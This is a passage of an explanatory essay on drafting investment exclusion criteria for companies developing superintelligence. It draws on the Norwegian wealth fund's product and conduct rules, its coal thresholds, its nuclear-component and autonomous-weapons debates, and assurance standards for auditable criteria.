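# Drafting investor exclusion criteria for superintelligence development

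## What is an exclusion criterion, and how does Norway's fund use one?

An exclusion criterion is a published rule that an investor uses to decide which companies it will refuse to own. Pension funds, insurers, churches and state savings funds keep such rules, usually to exclude tobacco, certain weapons, coal, and companies with a record of serious abuse. Because the investor writes the rule before applying it to individual companies, outsiders can check whether it treats similar companies alike. A tobacco company is easy to identify, but it is much less clear that anyone could write a workable rule for companies trying to build superintelligence, especially since every leading developer describes what it is building as beneficial.

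Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is a good place to start, because the Norwegian authorities have published its criteria, its list of excluded companies and, until recently, the reasoning behind each exclusion. The state saves its oil revenue in the fund, and the central bank, Norges Bank, manages it. The fund is worth $2.3 trillion, according to an October 2026 Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline as *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. Its legal aim is the highest possible return at an acceptable risk, and its managers must act responsibly within that aim, as the Norwegian government's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025) restates. At the end of 2025 the fund held shares in about 7,200 companies, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*. The Council, an independent body of five members, investigates those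 companies against the fund's ethical criteria.

Exclusion here means a decision, on ethical grounds, not to hold a company's shares or bonds. Divestment means selling what an investor already holds. The two often go together, but a manager may divest for purely financial reasons and buy the shares back next month, whereas an exclusion stands until someone revokes it. Observation is a formal watch on a company whose case for exclusion is uncertain or may change; the fund keeps its shares in the meantime. Engagement means trying, as a shareholder, to change a company's behavior through talks with management and votes at general meetings. The Norwegian guidelines call this the exercise of ownership rights.

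Superintelligence is AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. The companies most likely to reach either are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The total is the model's training compute. An investor can't tell from a company's accounts how close the company is to superintelligence, but might be able to find out the training compute and use it as a proxy, a measurable substitute for something nobody can measure directly.

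### The wording of the criteria

The guidelines that applied until 7 November 2025, which the Council on Ethics reprints in full, contain two types of criteria. The product-based criteria are in section 3. Its first paragraph bars the fund from investing in companies that "themselves or through entities they control" make tobacco, cannabis for recreational use, or weapons that "violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use". The drafters listed the weapons they meant: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cluster munitions, antipersonnel mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body.

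The phrase about control extends the rule to parent companies, so a holding company cannot escape it by making its cigarettes in a subsidiary. The rule does not cover a supermarket that sells cigarettes or a company with a small minority stake in a cigarette maker, because neither produces tobacco or controls a company that does. The weapons rule covers makers of "key components" as well as makers of finished weapons, and it includes companies that are developing a weapon or component but have not yet produced anything.

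The second paragraph of section 3 sets numerical thresholds for coal. It covers mining companies and power producers that meet any one of four conditions: they draw 30 per cent or more of their income from thermal coal (the kind that power stations burn), base 30 per cent or more of their operations on it, extract over 20 million tonnes of it a year, or have over 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. The wording is weaker than in the first paragraph, which says the fund "shall not" own a tobacco producer. For a coal company, exclusion or observation "may be decided", and Norges Bank had to give weight to the company's plans for cutting coal or expanding renewable energy. A company could therefore cross a threshold and stay in the portfolio under observation, as eleven coal companies did at the end of 2025.

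The conduct-based criteria stand in section 4. The fund could exclude a company, or place it under observation, where there was "an unacceptable risk that the company contributes to or is responsible for" one of eight kinds of wrong:

- serious or systematic violations of human rights;
- serious violations of individuals' rights in war or conflict;
- weapons sales to warring states that use the weapons in serious and systematic breach of the international rules on hostilities;
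- sales of weapons or military equipment to states whose government bonds the fund may not buy;
- severe environmental damage;
- greenhouse gas emissions that are unacceptable for the company as a whole;
- gross corruption or other serious financial crime;
- "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms".

"Unacceptable risk" makes the test forward-looking. Past conduct counts as evidence of what a company will probably do next, and a company that has stopped and is unlikely to start again should pass, however bad its history. US authorities had fined Toronto-Dominion Bank $3 billion for failing to stop money laundering, but in 2025 the Council proposed only observation because the fine and personnel changes gave some reason to expect improvement. Nobody has attached a probability to "unacceptable". The expert committees behind the guidelines wanted a high threshold,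 and the Council decides case by case whether a company is over it.

The phrase "contributes to" also matters, because in many cases somebody else, often a state, commits the actual wrong. The Graver Committee, whose report laid the foundation for the first guidelines, held that an investor is complicit only in acts it could reasonably have foreseen, and only where a systematic or causal link ties the company's operations to the act. The later Mestad Committee loosened this test somewhat. *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the Council on Ethics' review of its own decade, relies on the Mestad Committee's explanation that "contribute" has its everyday sense and does not mean legal complicity. A company is close enough to a business partner's violation if its actions or omissions cause, facilitate or encourage it. A looser connection may be enough if the violation is very serious and foreseeable.

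The last item on the list is a residual clause for grave wrongs that the drafters did not think of or did not want to name. The word "particularly" sets a higher threshold for it than for the named wrongs. The Council has used the clause to examine cruelty to farm animals, companies that may be assisting Russia's war against Ukraine, and damage to prehistoric cultural sites. Its operating plan for 2026 adds resource extraction in disputed territories (Etikkrådet, 2026). Neither section of the guidelines mentions artificial intelligence, so unless parliament or the ministry adds a criterion, a case against an AI developer would have to fit one of the named wrongs or fall under this clause.

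### Why a conduct rule needs a finding of fault

Under a product rule, the drafters make the moral judgement once, when they decide that the fund should not profit from a product. After that, the question for each company is whether it makes the product, which is a matter of fact. A cigarette maker is excluded however well it behaves, and the fund is not accusing it of misconduct. The Council on Ethics describes product exclusions as following "almost automatically" from the political instructions. Identifying every producer among thousands of companies takes work, and "key components" of nuclear weapons proved hard to interpret, but tobacco and cannabis raised no comparable problem.

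Conduct criteria can't work the same way, because the activity itself is usually legitimate. Mining, for example, is not on the list, so to exclude a mining company the Council has to show that its mines do severe damage, that the company is responsible for the damage or contributes to it, and that the damage will probably continue. The company can dispute each of these points. The guidelines gave all companies under consideration the right to present information and opinions early on, but only those facing exclusion for their conduct had the right to see the Council's draft recommendation and comment on it.

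A company excluded for its conduct can get off the list by reforming, but a tobacco producer can do so only by ceasing to produce tobacco. A product rule is thus easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it doesn't distinguish careful producers from careless ones. That limitation matters a lot to anyone who thinks some companies could build superintelligence responsibly, and very little to anyone who thinks nobody should be building it.

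### A case from start to finish

Until November 2025, a case began with the Council choosing which companies to examine. The Council takes up companies in which the fund has already invested and, under the product criteria, also companies in the fund's benchmark index. In August 2025 it told the Ministry of Finance that an objectionable company in the portfolio is therefore where its work starts, not a sign that the work has failed. Two hired monitoring services, one for products and one for conduct, search the news and databases. Campaign groups and individuals send in information. The Council also reviews whole industries where it expects problems, as it did with 44 casino and gambling companies in 2025.

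The Council on Ethics (Etikkrådet) assesses every company identified under a product criterion, but there are too many candidates under the conduct criteria, so it has to choose among them. It considers how grave and extensive the violations are, what consequences they have, how far the company is responsible, what it has done to repair the harm, and how likely it is to do the same again. The Council measures the company against well-established norms in international conventions or recognised guidelines, "where such exist" (translated), as they clearly do for forced labour.

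The Council on Ethics then investigates the company. It had a secretariat of nine people and a budget of 20.3 million kroner in 2025, so it cannot send inspectors everywhere. Staff interview experts and read open sources, and consultants sometimes visit factories or talk to workers. In the Gulf states, where the Council considers such visits too dangerous, it relies on reliable journalism and reports by credible campaign organisations. The Council also sends the company a letter with questions early on, and may count a failure to reply against it. It was in contact with 76 companies in 2025 and met 24 of them. The Council gives little weight to good written policies alone, because it has found that companies do not necessarily carry them out. It asks instead for risk assessments, whistleblowing reports, action plans and signs of support from senior management.

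Most cases end without a recommendation. Of the 261 that the Council opened in 2025, it closed 174 this way within the year. From 2015 to 2025 it assessed more than 1,000 cases, and Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on its advice.

When the evidence was strong enough, the Council sent Norges Bank a written recommendation explaining its grounds. The bank's Executive Board then decided. In conduct cases it could weigh the probability, severity and extent of future violations, the company's connection with them, and whether the company was doing what one could reasonably expect to reduce the risk. The Board did not repeat the investigation. In *Decision on exclusion of company from the Government Pension Fund Global*, published by Norges Bank Investment Management, the Board says it had not independently assessed every aspect of the recommendation but was satisfied that the case met the criteria.

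Before excluding a company, the Board also had to consider whether engagement would work better. The guidelines did not allow the Council to recommend engagement. The Board usually followed the Council's advice, but between 2015 and 2025 it placed under observation seven companies that the Council had wanted to exclude, and it chose engagement for ten others, including the mining groups Rio Tinto and South32 in 2025.

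The Council released its full recommendation when Norges Bank announced its decision, and the bank had to explain any departure from the advice. The time from recommendation to publication varied. The Council recommended excluding Caterpillar, the American maker of bulldozers, on 2 July 2025, and the public learned of it on 25 August. For RLX Technology, a tobacco case, the same steps took from June 2024 to January 2025.

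An exclusion has no fixed term. The Council reviews the excluded companies once a year and recommends that the bank revoke an exclusion if the grounds for it no longer exist. Twenty companies came off the list this way between 2015 and 2025. Observation normally lasts four years. Twelve observations ended between 2015 and 2025, two of them in exclusion.

### The list, and how the rules grew

At the end of 2025 the list contained 180 companies. Norges Bank had excluded 65 of them on its own initiative, all for coal, and the other 115 had gone through the Council. Another 20 companies were under observation. Sorted by criterion, the names published by the Council on Ethics give these totals:

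| Criterion | Kind | Companies excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mining or coal-fired power | Product | 65 |
| Severe environmental damage | Conduct | 27 |
| Individuals' rights in war or conflict | Conduct | 21 |
| Tobacco | Product | 19 |
| Nuclear weapons | Product | 14 |
| Human rights | Conduct | 10 |
| Environmental damage and human rights together | Conduct | 4 |
| Corruption and other financial crime | Conduct | 4 |
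| Greenhouse gas emissions | Conduct | 4 |
| Cannabis | Product | 4 |
| Weapons sales (two criteria) | Conduct | 3 |
| Residual clause | Conduct | 3 |
| Cluster munitions | Product | 2 |

Product rules account for 104 exclusions and conduct rules for 76. The product rules required much less investigation, and the coal rule, the only one with numerical thresholds, produced more exclusions than any other rule. The residual clause has produced three: Delek Group, Elbit Systems and Evraz.

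The system dates from 2004, when an order in council of 19 November gave the guidelines their legal basis. New guidelines followed on 1 January 2010, and the oldest tobacco entries in *Observation and exclusion of companies*, Norges Bank Investment Management's public list, date from that month. The Ministry of Finance made the decisions until 1 January 2015, when the power passed to Norges Bank's Executive Board under another new set of guidelines.

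Two large revisions followed, in 2016 and 2021. In 2016 the ministry introduced the coal criterion and the conduct criterion on greenhouse gas emissions. The coal criterion at first used only a 30 per cent share as its test, and absolute limits in tonnes and megawatts were added in 2019. The 2021 revision, which mostly followed the Mestad Committee, added cannabis and the sale of weapons to states that misuse them in war, widened the corruption criterion to cover other serious financial crime, and extended the nuclear weapons criterion to delivery systems such as submarines. It also confirmed that the criteria are separate standards, whose threshold for exclusion does not follow directly from the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies or the UN's principles on business and human rights. In 2022 Norges Bank gained the power to exclude companies over their emissions without waiting for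 the Council. *Hvor ansvarlig er Oljefondet*, a report by ForUM, a Norwegian network of civil society organisations, records in a footnote that the last amendment dates from 5 September 2022.

The criteria have changed every few years. Each time, the government or parliament has decided the new wording, and the Council has applied it. The Council attributes only 13 of the 88 exclusions it obtained after 2015 to these revisions. Those figures leave out the coal exclusions, in which the Council had no part.

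### What changed in November 2025

On 7 November 2025, after a dispute involving the United States, the government suspended the system and put temporary rules in its place. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), in the official English text, keep both lists of criteria, including "itself or through entities they control", "unacceptable risk" and the residual clause, but change what happens to a company that meets a criterion. The guidelines' purpose was previously to keep the fund from owning companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations, and is now to identify such companies, "with an aim to potentially inform ownership activities by Norges Bank".

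The Council no longer recommends exclusion or observation. Instead, it informs the bank through what it calls risk assessments, and it intends to apply the same threshold to these as it did to its recommendations. The bank may then talk to the company, vote against its board, or sell the shares under its ordinary investment mandate, but it doesn't have to do any of these. The Council does not publish its risk assessments. It still recommends revoking old exclusions and observations, and it publishes those recommendations. Companies used to have the right to see and answer a draft, but the interim text contains no equivalent.

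The lists of excluded companies and companies under observation can therefore shrink but not grow, since the Council may advise ending an observation but not turning it into an exclusion. By mid-October 2026 the fund had made no divestments under the new procedure, according to the Reuters report. HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran* reports that a government committee has since proposed permanent rules. Parliament has yet to decide on them. The repealed guidelines remain the better model for drafting a criterion, because they show what a rule needs in order to lead to an exclusion.

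### What makes a criterion auditable

A criterion is auditable if independent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same result when applying it to a company. Accountants have thought about this for longer than ethical investors have. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner, usually an accountant, checks a company's claim about, for example, its carbon emissions or its compliance with a code against stated criteria and reports the result. The general standard for such work outside ordinary financial audits is ISAE 3000 (Revised), *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under paragraph 24, the practitioner must establish before accepting the job that the criteria are suitable, which means they have five characteristics: relevance, completeness, reliability,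 neutrality and understandability. The definitions below come from guidance by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), and the examples are mostly variations on the fund's coal rule.

Relevance means that the criterion leads to conclusions that help its users decide. An investor that doesn't want to contribute to coal burning can base its decision on how many tonnes a company extracts, but the number of pits the company operates would be of little use.

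A criterion is complete when it includes every factor that could change the conclusion. The 2016 coal rule was incomplete because it measured only coal's share of a company's business, so a very large and diversified company could mine a great deal of coal and remain under 30 per cent. The 2019 limits corrected this.

A criterion is reliable if similarly qualified people who use it in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Two analysts with the same accounts should agree on the share of a company's income that comes from coal, but they may well disagree about whether its damage to a forest is "severe".

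Neutral criteria produce unbiased conclusions. If a coal rule let each company choose which year the investor judged, every company would choose its best year, and the results would favour the companies even if each calculation were correct.

Understandability means that the conclusion should be clear and comprehensive, and that people should not be able to interpret it in significantly different ways. For example, everyone would understand "This company produces cannabis for recreational use" in much the same way, but someone reading "This company's emissions are unacceptable" would have to guess what threshold was used.

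Of the five, reliability is closest to the ordinary meaning of "auditable". The other four are needed because a rule can be perfectly repeatable and still useless. For example, if a rule excluded every company whose name begins with O, any two assessors would produce the same list, and it would include OpenAI if OpenAI were publicly traded, but the rule would be irrelevant to any purpose an investor might have.

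ICAEW adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Under its test for rules taken from law, a rule is too vague to use by itself if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under it. Applied to investment, a criterion fails this test if one assessor could exclude a company and another clear it on the same evidence, without either misreading the words. Most of the fund's conduct criteria fail on their wording alone. When a law is too vague, the company can write down how it has interpreted it, and the accountant then audits against the law and the interpretation together. The committee reports behind the Norwegian guidelines similarly clarify words like "contributes", and the Council further reduces disagreement by investigating several companies in one industry side by side to calibrate its findings. A criterion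 can therefore be more or less auditable, and this may depend in good part on documents other than the criterion itself.

A less demanding audit would not solve the problem. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance, the more thorough kind, are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and vice versa. A practitioner who discovers after accepting the engagement that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. One who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

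Paragraph 24 of the IAASB standard also requires the practitioner to expect to be able to obtain the evidence, a condition unrelated to drafting. In 2025, the Council looked at producers of PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals. It could not find out which substances the companies made or in what quantities, so it could not tell the worse producers from the better ones. It dropped the inquiry, although the guidelines already included "severe environmental damage".

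## What do earlier product exclusions show about drafting?

Outsiders can usually find out whether a company makes cigarettes or mines coal, unlike whether it makes PFAS, so most of the difficulty in excluding those products is in the wording. The drafter of a product rule must choose a verb (make, develop, sell), name the product so that others will recognise it, and decide whether a small amount counts. Norway's fund made these choices differently for tobacco, cluster munitions, coal and nuclear weapons. Its overseers have also considered a rule for a weapon whose definition governments still dispute, but have so far declined to adopt one.

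### Tobacco and cannabis

The tobacco rule in the Norwegian government's *Product-based criteria* covers companies that "produce tobacco or tobacco-products". It sets no minimum, so it applies equally to Philip Morris and to a food group that earns a thousandth of its income from one cigarette factory. Nobody has to calculate a share of income or choose an accounting year, and a company can't avoid exclusion by expanding its other businesses. It can dispute only whether it makes the product or controls the subsidiary that does. This is harsh on the food group, but the group can become eligible again by selling the factory.

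Even this short rule has changed since Norges Bank Investment Management (2017) printed the guidelines, when it read only "produce tobacco". Under that wording, a company that buys cured leaf from farmers and rolls it into cigarettes could have argued that it produces cigarettes but not tobacco. The later, longer wording rules out that argument.

Finding the producers is harder than judging them, because the screening services that the Council on Ethics hires may not cover every company in such a large fund. Two assessors could interpret the rule the same way and still produce different lists if one had a better database.

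A clear rule also needs a norm behind it, which the authorities explained most fully for cannabis. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2021* (2021), the Mestad Committee discussed a cannabis criterion but did not propose one. The government added it anyway. Its reasons, given in the ministry's *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021), were that Norway prohibits cannabis production and has ratified the international drug control conventions. The government declined to exclude alcohol makers, gambling companies or weapons producers in general because it saw no broad consensus in Norwegian society for doing so. A rule against brewers would be as easy to audit as the rule against cigarette makers, but it lacks political support, which better drafting can't supply.

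### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives fail to go off at first, then kill people years later. The fund's rule doesn't define the weapon it names, but an assessor can find a definition in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in 2008.

The Convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It leaves out munitions that dispense smoke or flares, those for air defence only, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It also leaves out a munition that meets all of the following conditions:

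- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Suppose a company makes an artillery shell containing two six-kilogram submunitions, each with a target sensor and both electronic features. The shell falls outside the definition, but removing the self-deactivating feature or increasing the number of submunitions to ten would make it a cluster munition. An engineer can classify the shell from its specifications without deciding whether it is inhumane, because the negotiators have already made that judgement. The company can still contest the measurements or redesign the shell to meet the exemption. Such a redesign does some good if the conditions reduce the danger to civilians.

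The Convention binds governments, not companies. The Council on Ethics still calls the conventions cited in the guidelines' background papers an important point of reference, but adds that it is sometimes hard to tell what they imply for a company.

The European Union used looser wording in 2020 for its Paris-aligned benchmarks, which are share indices that follow a path for cutting emissions. These indices must exclude companies involved in "any activities related to controversial weapons". The Norwegian rule covers companies that develop or produce the weapon or a key component, whereas the EU wording could also cover the haulage firm that transports it or the bank that lends to the factory. Index providers therefore have to decide for themselves how broadly to apply it, and two careful providers may well decide differently.

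### Thermal coal

The coal exclusion needed numerical limits because the objection to coal is one of degree. Many large mining and power companies have some coal, and an investor who refused all of them would lose much of both industries. The fund chose its four limits (30 per cent of income or of operations, 20 million tonnes a year, 10,000 megawatts) to cover most of the coal without covering most of the companies, not because coal becomes wrong at those levels.

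The 2016 rule contained only the percentages. The table shows how they would have applied to three invented mining companies, assuming that thermal coal sells for $100 a tonne and makes up about the same share of each company's operations as of its income.

| Company | Total income | Coal mined per year | Coal's share of income | 30 per cent limit | 20-million-tonne limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
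| Diversified miner | $50 billion | 25 million tonnes | 5% | Under | Over |
| Coal specialist | $500 million | 3 million tonnes | 60% | Over | Under |
| Mid-sized miner | $10 billion | 15 million tonnes | 15% | Under | Under |

Under the percentages alone, the fund could exclude the specialist but not the diversified miner, which digs up eight times as much coal. The tonnage limit added in 2019 lets the fund exclude the diversified miner too, but not the mid-sized miner, which extracts five times as much as the specialist. The megawatt limit works the same way for electricity. A producer with 50,000 megawatts of capacity, 12,000 of them coal-fired, is at 24 per cent, so it exceeds the absolute limit but not the percentage limit. The rule counts capacity rather than output, so it includes idle power stations.

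Another weakness of a percentage is that it can change when the amount of coal a company mines does not. A company that earns $320 million of its $1 billion income from coal has a coal share of 32 per cent. If it buys a copper business with an income of $100 million, that share falls to 29 per cent, though it mines as much coal as before. A price rise can have the opposite effect. If a company earns $200 million of its $1 billion income from coal and the coal price doubles, its share rises from 20 to 33 per cent with the same output.

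An absolute limit prevents both, but a company can get under it by splitting. The diversified miner could split into two listed companies that each mine 12.5 million tonnes, and neither would exceed any limit. Using both kinds of limit makes evasion harder because the company has to stay under two unrelated limits at once. Anyone who sets a threshold for AI developers in training compute or research spending should expect the same manoeuvres.

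The EU's benchmark rules use a percentage alone, excluding companies that derive one per cent or more of their revenue from coal. This covers all three companies in the table, but a conglomerate with revenue of $500 billion could mine 25 million tonnes and avoid exclusion because coal made up only half a per cent of its revenue.

The Norwegian limits appear to have worked. *Meldingen Statens pensjonsfond 2022* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2022) reports that companies accounting for 95 per cent of coal extraction and 80 per cent of coal-fired power production were excluded or under observation by 2022, but it does not give the total these percentages are based on. Norges Bank thought the criterion was mainly working as intended, and parliament's finance committee agreed to leave it unchanged.

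Companies can argue mostly about their plans, which Norges Bank had to give weight to. Suppose two power producers each have 11,000 megawatts of coal capacity, and one has set a date next year for closing 1,500 megawatts, while the other has announced an ambition to move away from coal over time. Any two assessors would agree that both companies are over the limit today, but they could disagree about whether to believe the plans. The bank might reasonably put the company with the closing date under observation and exclude the other. The coal rule thus sets an auditable limit for which companies come up for a decision, but leaves the decision itself to the bank's discretion.

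### Nuclear weapons and their components

The weapons rule covers arms that violate fundamental humanitarian principles "through their normal use", meaning when soldiers use them as their designers intended. A rifle maker is not covered, because soldiers can fire rifles lawfully at other soldiers, even though someone could also use one to commit a massacre. Assessors hardly ever have to apply the phrase, because the authorities list the types of weapon they mean.

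For years the list of weapons was not in the rule itself. The 2017 text referred only to companies that "produce weapons" of this kind, and the Ministry of Finance named the types in its annual white paper to parliament. The Mestad Committee proposed adding the list to the guidelines, along with the words "develop" and "key components". The Norwegian government's *Values and Responsibility* (2020), the English summary of the Committee's report, explains that this would bring the wording into line with the Council's existing practice. Anyone auditing exclusion decisions against the 2017 text alone would have struggled to explain why the fund had excluded makers of components.

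The word "key" is difficult to apply because a nuclear weapon contains hundreds of components, and the Council on Ethics notes that all of them are necessary and tailored for this use. The two tests a drafter would probably try first, whether the weapon needs the part and whether the part was made specially for it, would therefore cover every component. The Council thought that excluding every supplier of such parts would be far-reaching and very difficult in practice, so it had to judge which parts matter most. In 2017 it hired a nuclear weapons expert to help.

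A company that sells a standard pressure valve to breweries, hospitals and a warhead plant should be safe from exclusion, even if the plant depends on the valve, because the valve was not tailored for weapons. If the company then designs a special version for the warhead, it is making a tailored and necessary component, and exclusion depends on whether the valve is also a key one, which the wording of the rule doesn't settle. The company's other work makes no difference, because the nuclear rule, like the tobacco rule, sets no minimum share of a company's business. In October 2026, Sky News Arabia's *صندوق النرويج" قد يعود للاستثمار في شركات الأسلحة النووية* counted 14 companies excluded for nuclear weapons, including Airbus, Boeing and Safran, which are all large suppliers to civil aviation.

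The expert and the Council had the most difficulty with vehicles that carry the weapon. The Council did not consider a submarine sufficient grounds for exclusion. The Mestad Committee disagreed and proposed covering platforms "which can only be used for the delivery of nuclear weapons", and the government accepted this in 2021. The Council later described the result as excluding companies that make submarines "capable of carrying" a nuclear weapon. Both wordings cover a submarine built to launch nuclear ballistic missiles. But the Council's would also exclude the manufacturer of a bomber that can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs, while the committee's would not, because the bomber has other uses. Drafters of AI exclusions will face the same choice, because nearly everything an AI developer makes has several uses.

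According to the committee, extending the rule to submarines required a change in how the Council applied the wording, but not in the wording itself. A company could therefore have gone from eligible to excluded from one year to the next without doing anything new.

Most of the recorded opposition to the nuclear rule comes from outside the companies. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, wanted the Council to change its screening method and exclude more producers. In 2025 three members of parliament proposed letting the fund invest in makers of nuclear components. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg replied in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Svar på representantforslag 116 S (2024–2025)* (2025) that the fund mostly buys existing shares from other investors, so its choices have little effect on the arms industry's financing. He warned against frequent changes to individual criteria, partly because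 the criteria affect one another. For example, the Council had found few arms companies to investigate over the war in Gaza because the nuclear rule had already removed most weapons producers based in countries outside the Arms Trade Treaty. In October 2026 a government committee nonetheless proposed exempting producers in allied nuclear states.

### The rule on autonomous weapons that Norway did not adopt

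The closest precedent for a superintelligence criterion is a proposal to exclude makers of lethal autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding that they should. The Council on Ethics announced in its annual report for 2015 that it would begin monitoring companies that might be developing them. It wanted to find out whether the existing guidelines already ruled out these investments. This account comes from *The weapon criterion and the development of autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for international rules on such weapons.

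Five years later, Mestad, Andresen and colleagues (2020), in *Verdier og ansvar*, unanimously recommended changes to the guidelines that included adding lethal autonomous weapons to the list. They argued that once automation amounts to autonomy, people hand machines the decision to use force as well as its execution, so a system without meaningful human oversight could choose when, how and against whom to use lethal force. The committee granted that such machines might one day distinguish civilians from military targets well enough to satisfy humanitarian law. It would still have objected, because that law presupposes that someone is accountable for an attack, and autonomy would erode that accountability. This objection is a natural basis for a product rule because better engineering would not resolve it.

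No treaty banned lethal autonomous weapons, so the committee cited the Martens clause instead, as the Norwegian Red Cross recalls in a letter about the later review of the guidelines. This old provision of the laws of war protects people through humanitarian principles and the dictates of public conscience even where no treaty covers the case. In the draft rule, the committee added "lethal autonomous weapons" to the end of the list without defining the term.

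The Norwegian government rejected the proposal on 9 April 2021. In its announcement, the Ministry of Finance agreed that the weapons were fundamentally problematic but objected that they had no clear definition and that, according to the committee, nobody had yet used them. It promised to keep examining a possible criterion in light of the international talks. The list adopted that year ends with cluster munitions.

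The objection that nobody had used autonomous weapons depends on how they are defined, and the definition is missing. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes them as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. By that description, navies have had autonomous weapons for decades, because some ship-mounted guns can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. The committee evidently had something narrower in mind than the Red Cross description. An investor using the Red Cross description might have to exclude the makers of these defensive guns, which few people find abhorrent, while the committee's narrower idea might leave no companies to exclude.

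The majority of parliament's finance committee wrote in 2021 that it expected a product criterion for autonomous weapons once a sufficiently precise definition existed. The following year the Norwegian Ministry of Finance told the Council that a criterion would first need "a reasonable and agreed understanding" (translated) of what these weapons are, and that governments had not reached one. Stoltenberg gave the same explanation in April 2025, writing that there was no agreed definition or delimitation and that talks were continuing under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and at the UN. By then the ministry no longer mentioned that the weapons were not in use.

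Ministers of different parties have for years said that the obstacle was the lack of an agreed definition. I think the lack of agreement mattered more than the lack of a definition. Norway could have written a definition for its own fund, and it had gone ahead without international agreement before. According to Stop Killer Robots, the types of weapon behind the exclusions did not change between 2004 and 2015, so the fund already had a rule against cluster munitions before the Convention defined them in 2008. The term "key components" has never had a settled meaning. The difference may be that people could point to existing cluster bombs and agree about most of them, but they disagreed about even the central cases of autonomous weapons.

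One way around the problem was PAX's recommendation to make "meaningful human control" a principle for assessing weapon systems, so that the Council would look at how a system works instead of what type it belongs to. The drafters would not have needed a list, but assessors would have had to decide how much control is meaningful. The Mestad Committee had also meant the list of weapons to be read as not necessarily exhaustive, so the Council could in principle have argued that autonomous weapons fell under the general wording about humanitarian principles. The fund has not excluded any company on that basis.

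The Norwegian Red Cross has since made a more modest suggestion, that the criterion specify which types of autonomous weapon it covers. It still considers the committee's reasoning sound, and thinks international developments since 2020 now make this sensible. A narrower rule would leave out some weapons that its supporters dislike, but would cover others now. The 2026 committee seems not to have taken up the idea. Sky News Arabia reports that the committee would leave the exclusion criteria unchanged except on nuclear weapons.

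### What made the rules workable

A precise exclusion rule can still have little effect. The fund has long had a rule against investing in companies that sell weapons to states whose government bonds it may not buy. The Mestad Committee called the bond restriction objective and straightforward, but observed that it had had little real significance, because in 2020 it applied only to Syria and North Korea, where the fund would not have invested anyway. A superintelligence rule could be equally exact but set a threshold so high that no company would reach it.

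It also helped that the rules rest on facts about the company itself. The committee considered using published rankings and indices to restrict investments by country, but found none suitable for a fixed rule because their accuracy varied and they carried considerable uncertainty. It accepted that the Council could use them as background. Tonnes of coal and the number of submunitions in a shell are better suited to a fixed rule, because a company has to know them to run its business and others can often check them.

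The supporting documents mattered almost as much as the rules. The Council on Ethics asked for guidelines that were as clear as possible, with "unambiguous directions" in the supporting documents, in *Consultation NOU 2020* (2020), its response to the Mestad report. It had learned from nuclear components that experts could advise on where exclusion should stop, but that politicians might have to decide. When the submarine question became too contentious, the committee and then the government settled on an answer, which the Council could then apply.

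The verb will need the most care in a superintelligence exclusion. The tobacco and cannabis rules use "produce", but a rule against companies that "produce superintelligence" would cover nobody today. The weapons rule uses "develop or produce", which works for a company designing a new cluster bomb because everyone knows what the finished weapon will be. There is no finished superintelligence to compare a company's work with, and most of the time that work will look the same as building a better chatbot.

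## Can superintelligence be defined precisely enough to exclude?

The simplest draft would put superintelligence on the fund's product list, next to tobacco and cannabis, and exclude companies that "develop or produce" it. An assessor would then need a definition. Many exist, mostly written by people warning about the technology or drafting laws on it, and they differ in ways that would change which companies the fund excludes.

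### How much better, than whom, and at what?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term, tentatively defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". To apply this definition, an assessor would have to decide how large a margin counts as "greatly", which humans to test, and who chooses the domains. This looseness does no harm in Bostrom's book, where the definition only had to identify the subject.

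Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to be more exact in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper defines superintelligence as superhuman performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An assessor could find the 90th percentile for translation by giving a few hundred translators the same test. Nobody can test all humans, so in practice the top level would mean beating the best known performer. The paper leaves open which tasks to include. It also rates what a system can do whether or not anyone has deployed it, so an assessor would have to find out about a company's unreleased models.

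The definition with the most public support comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. The statement has over 71,000 signatures and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. An introductory paragraph, rather than the sentence people signed, defines the term in passing when it mentions companies that want to build AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

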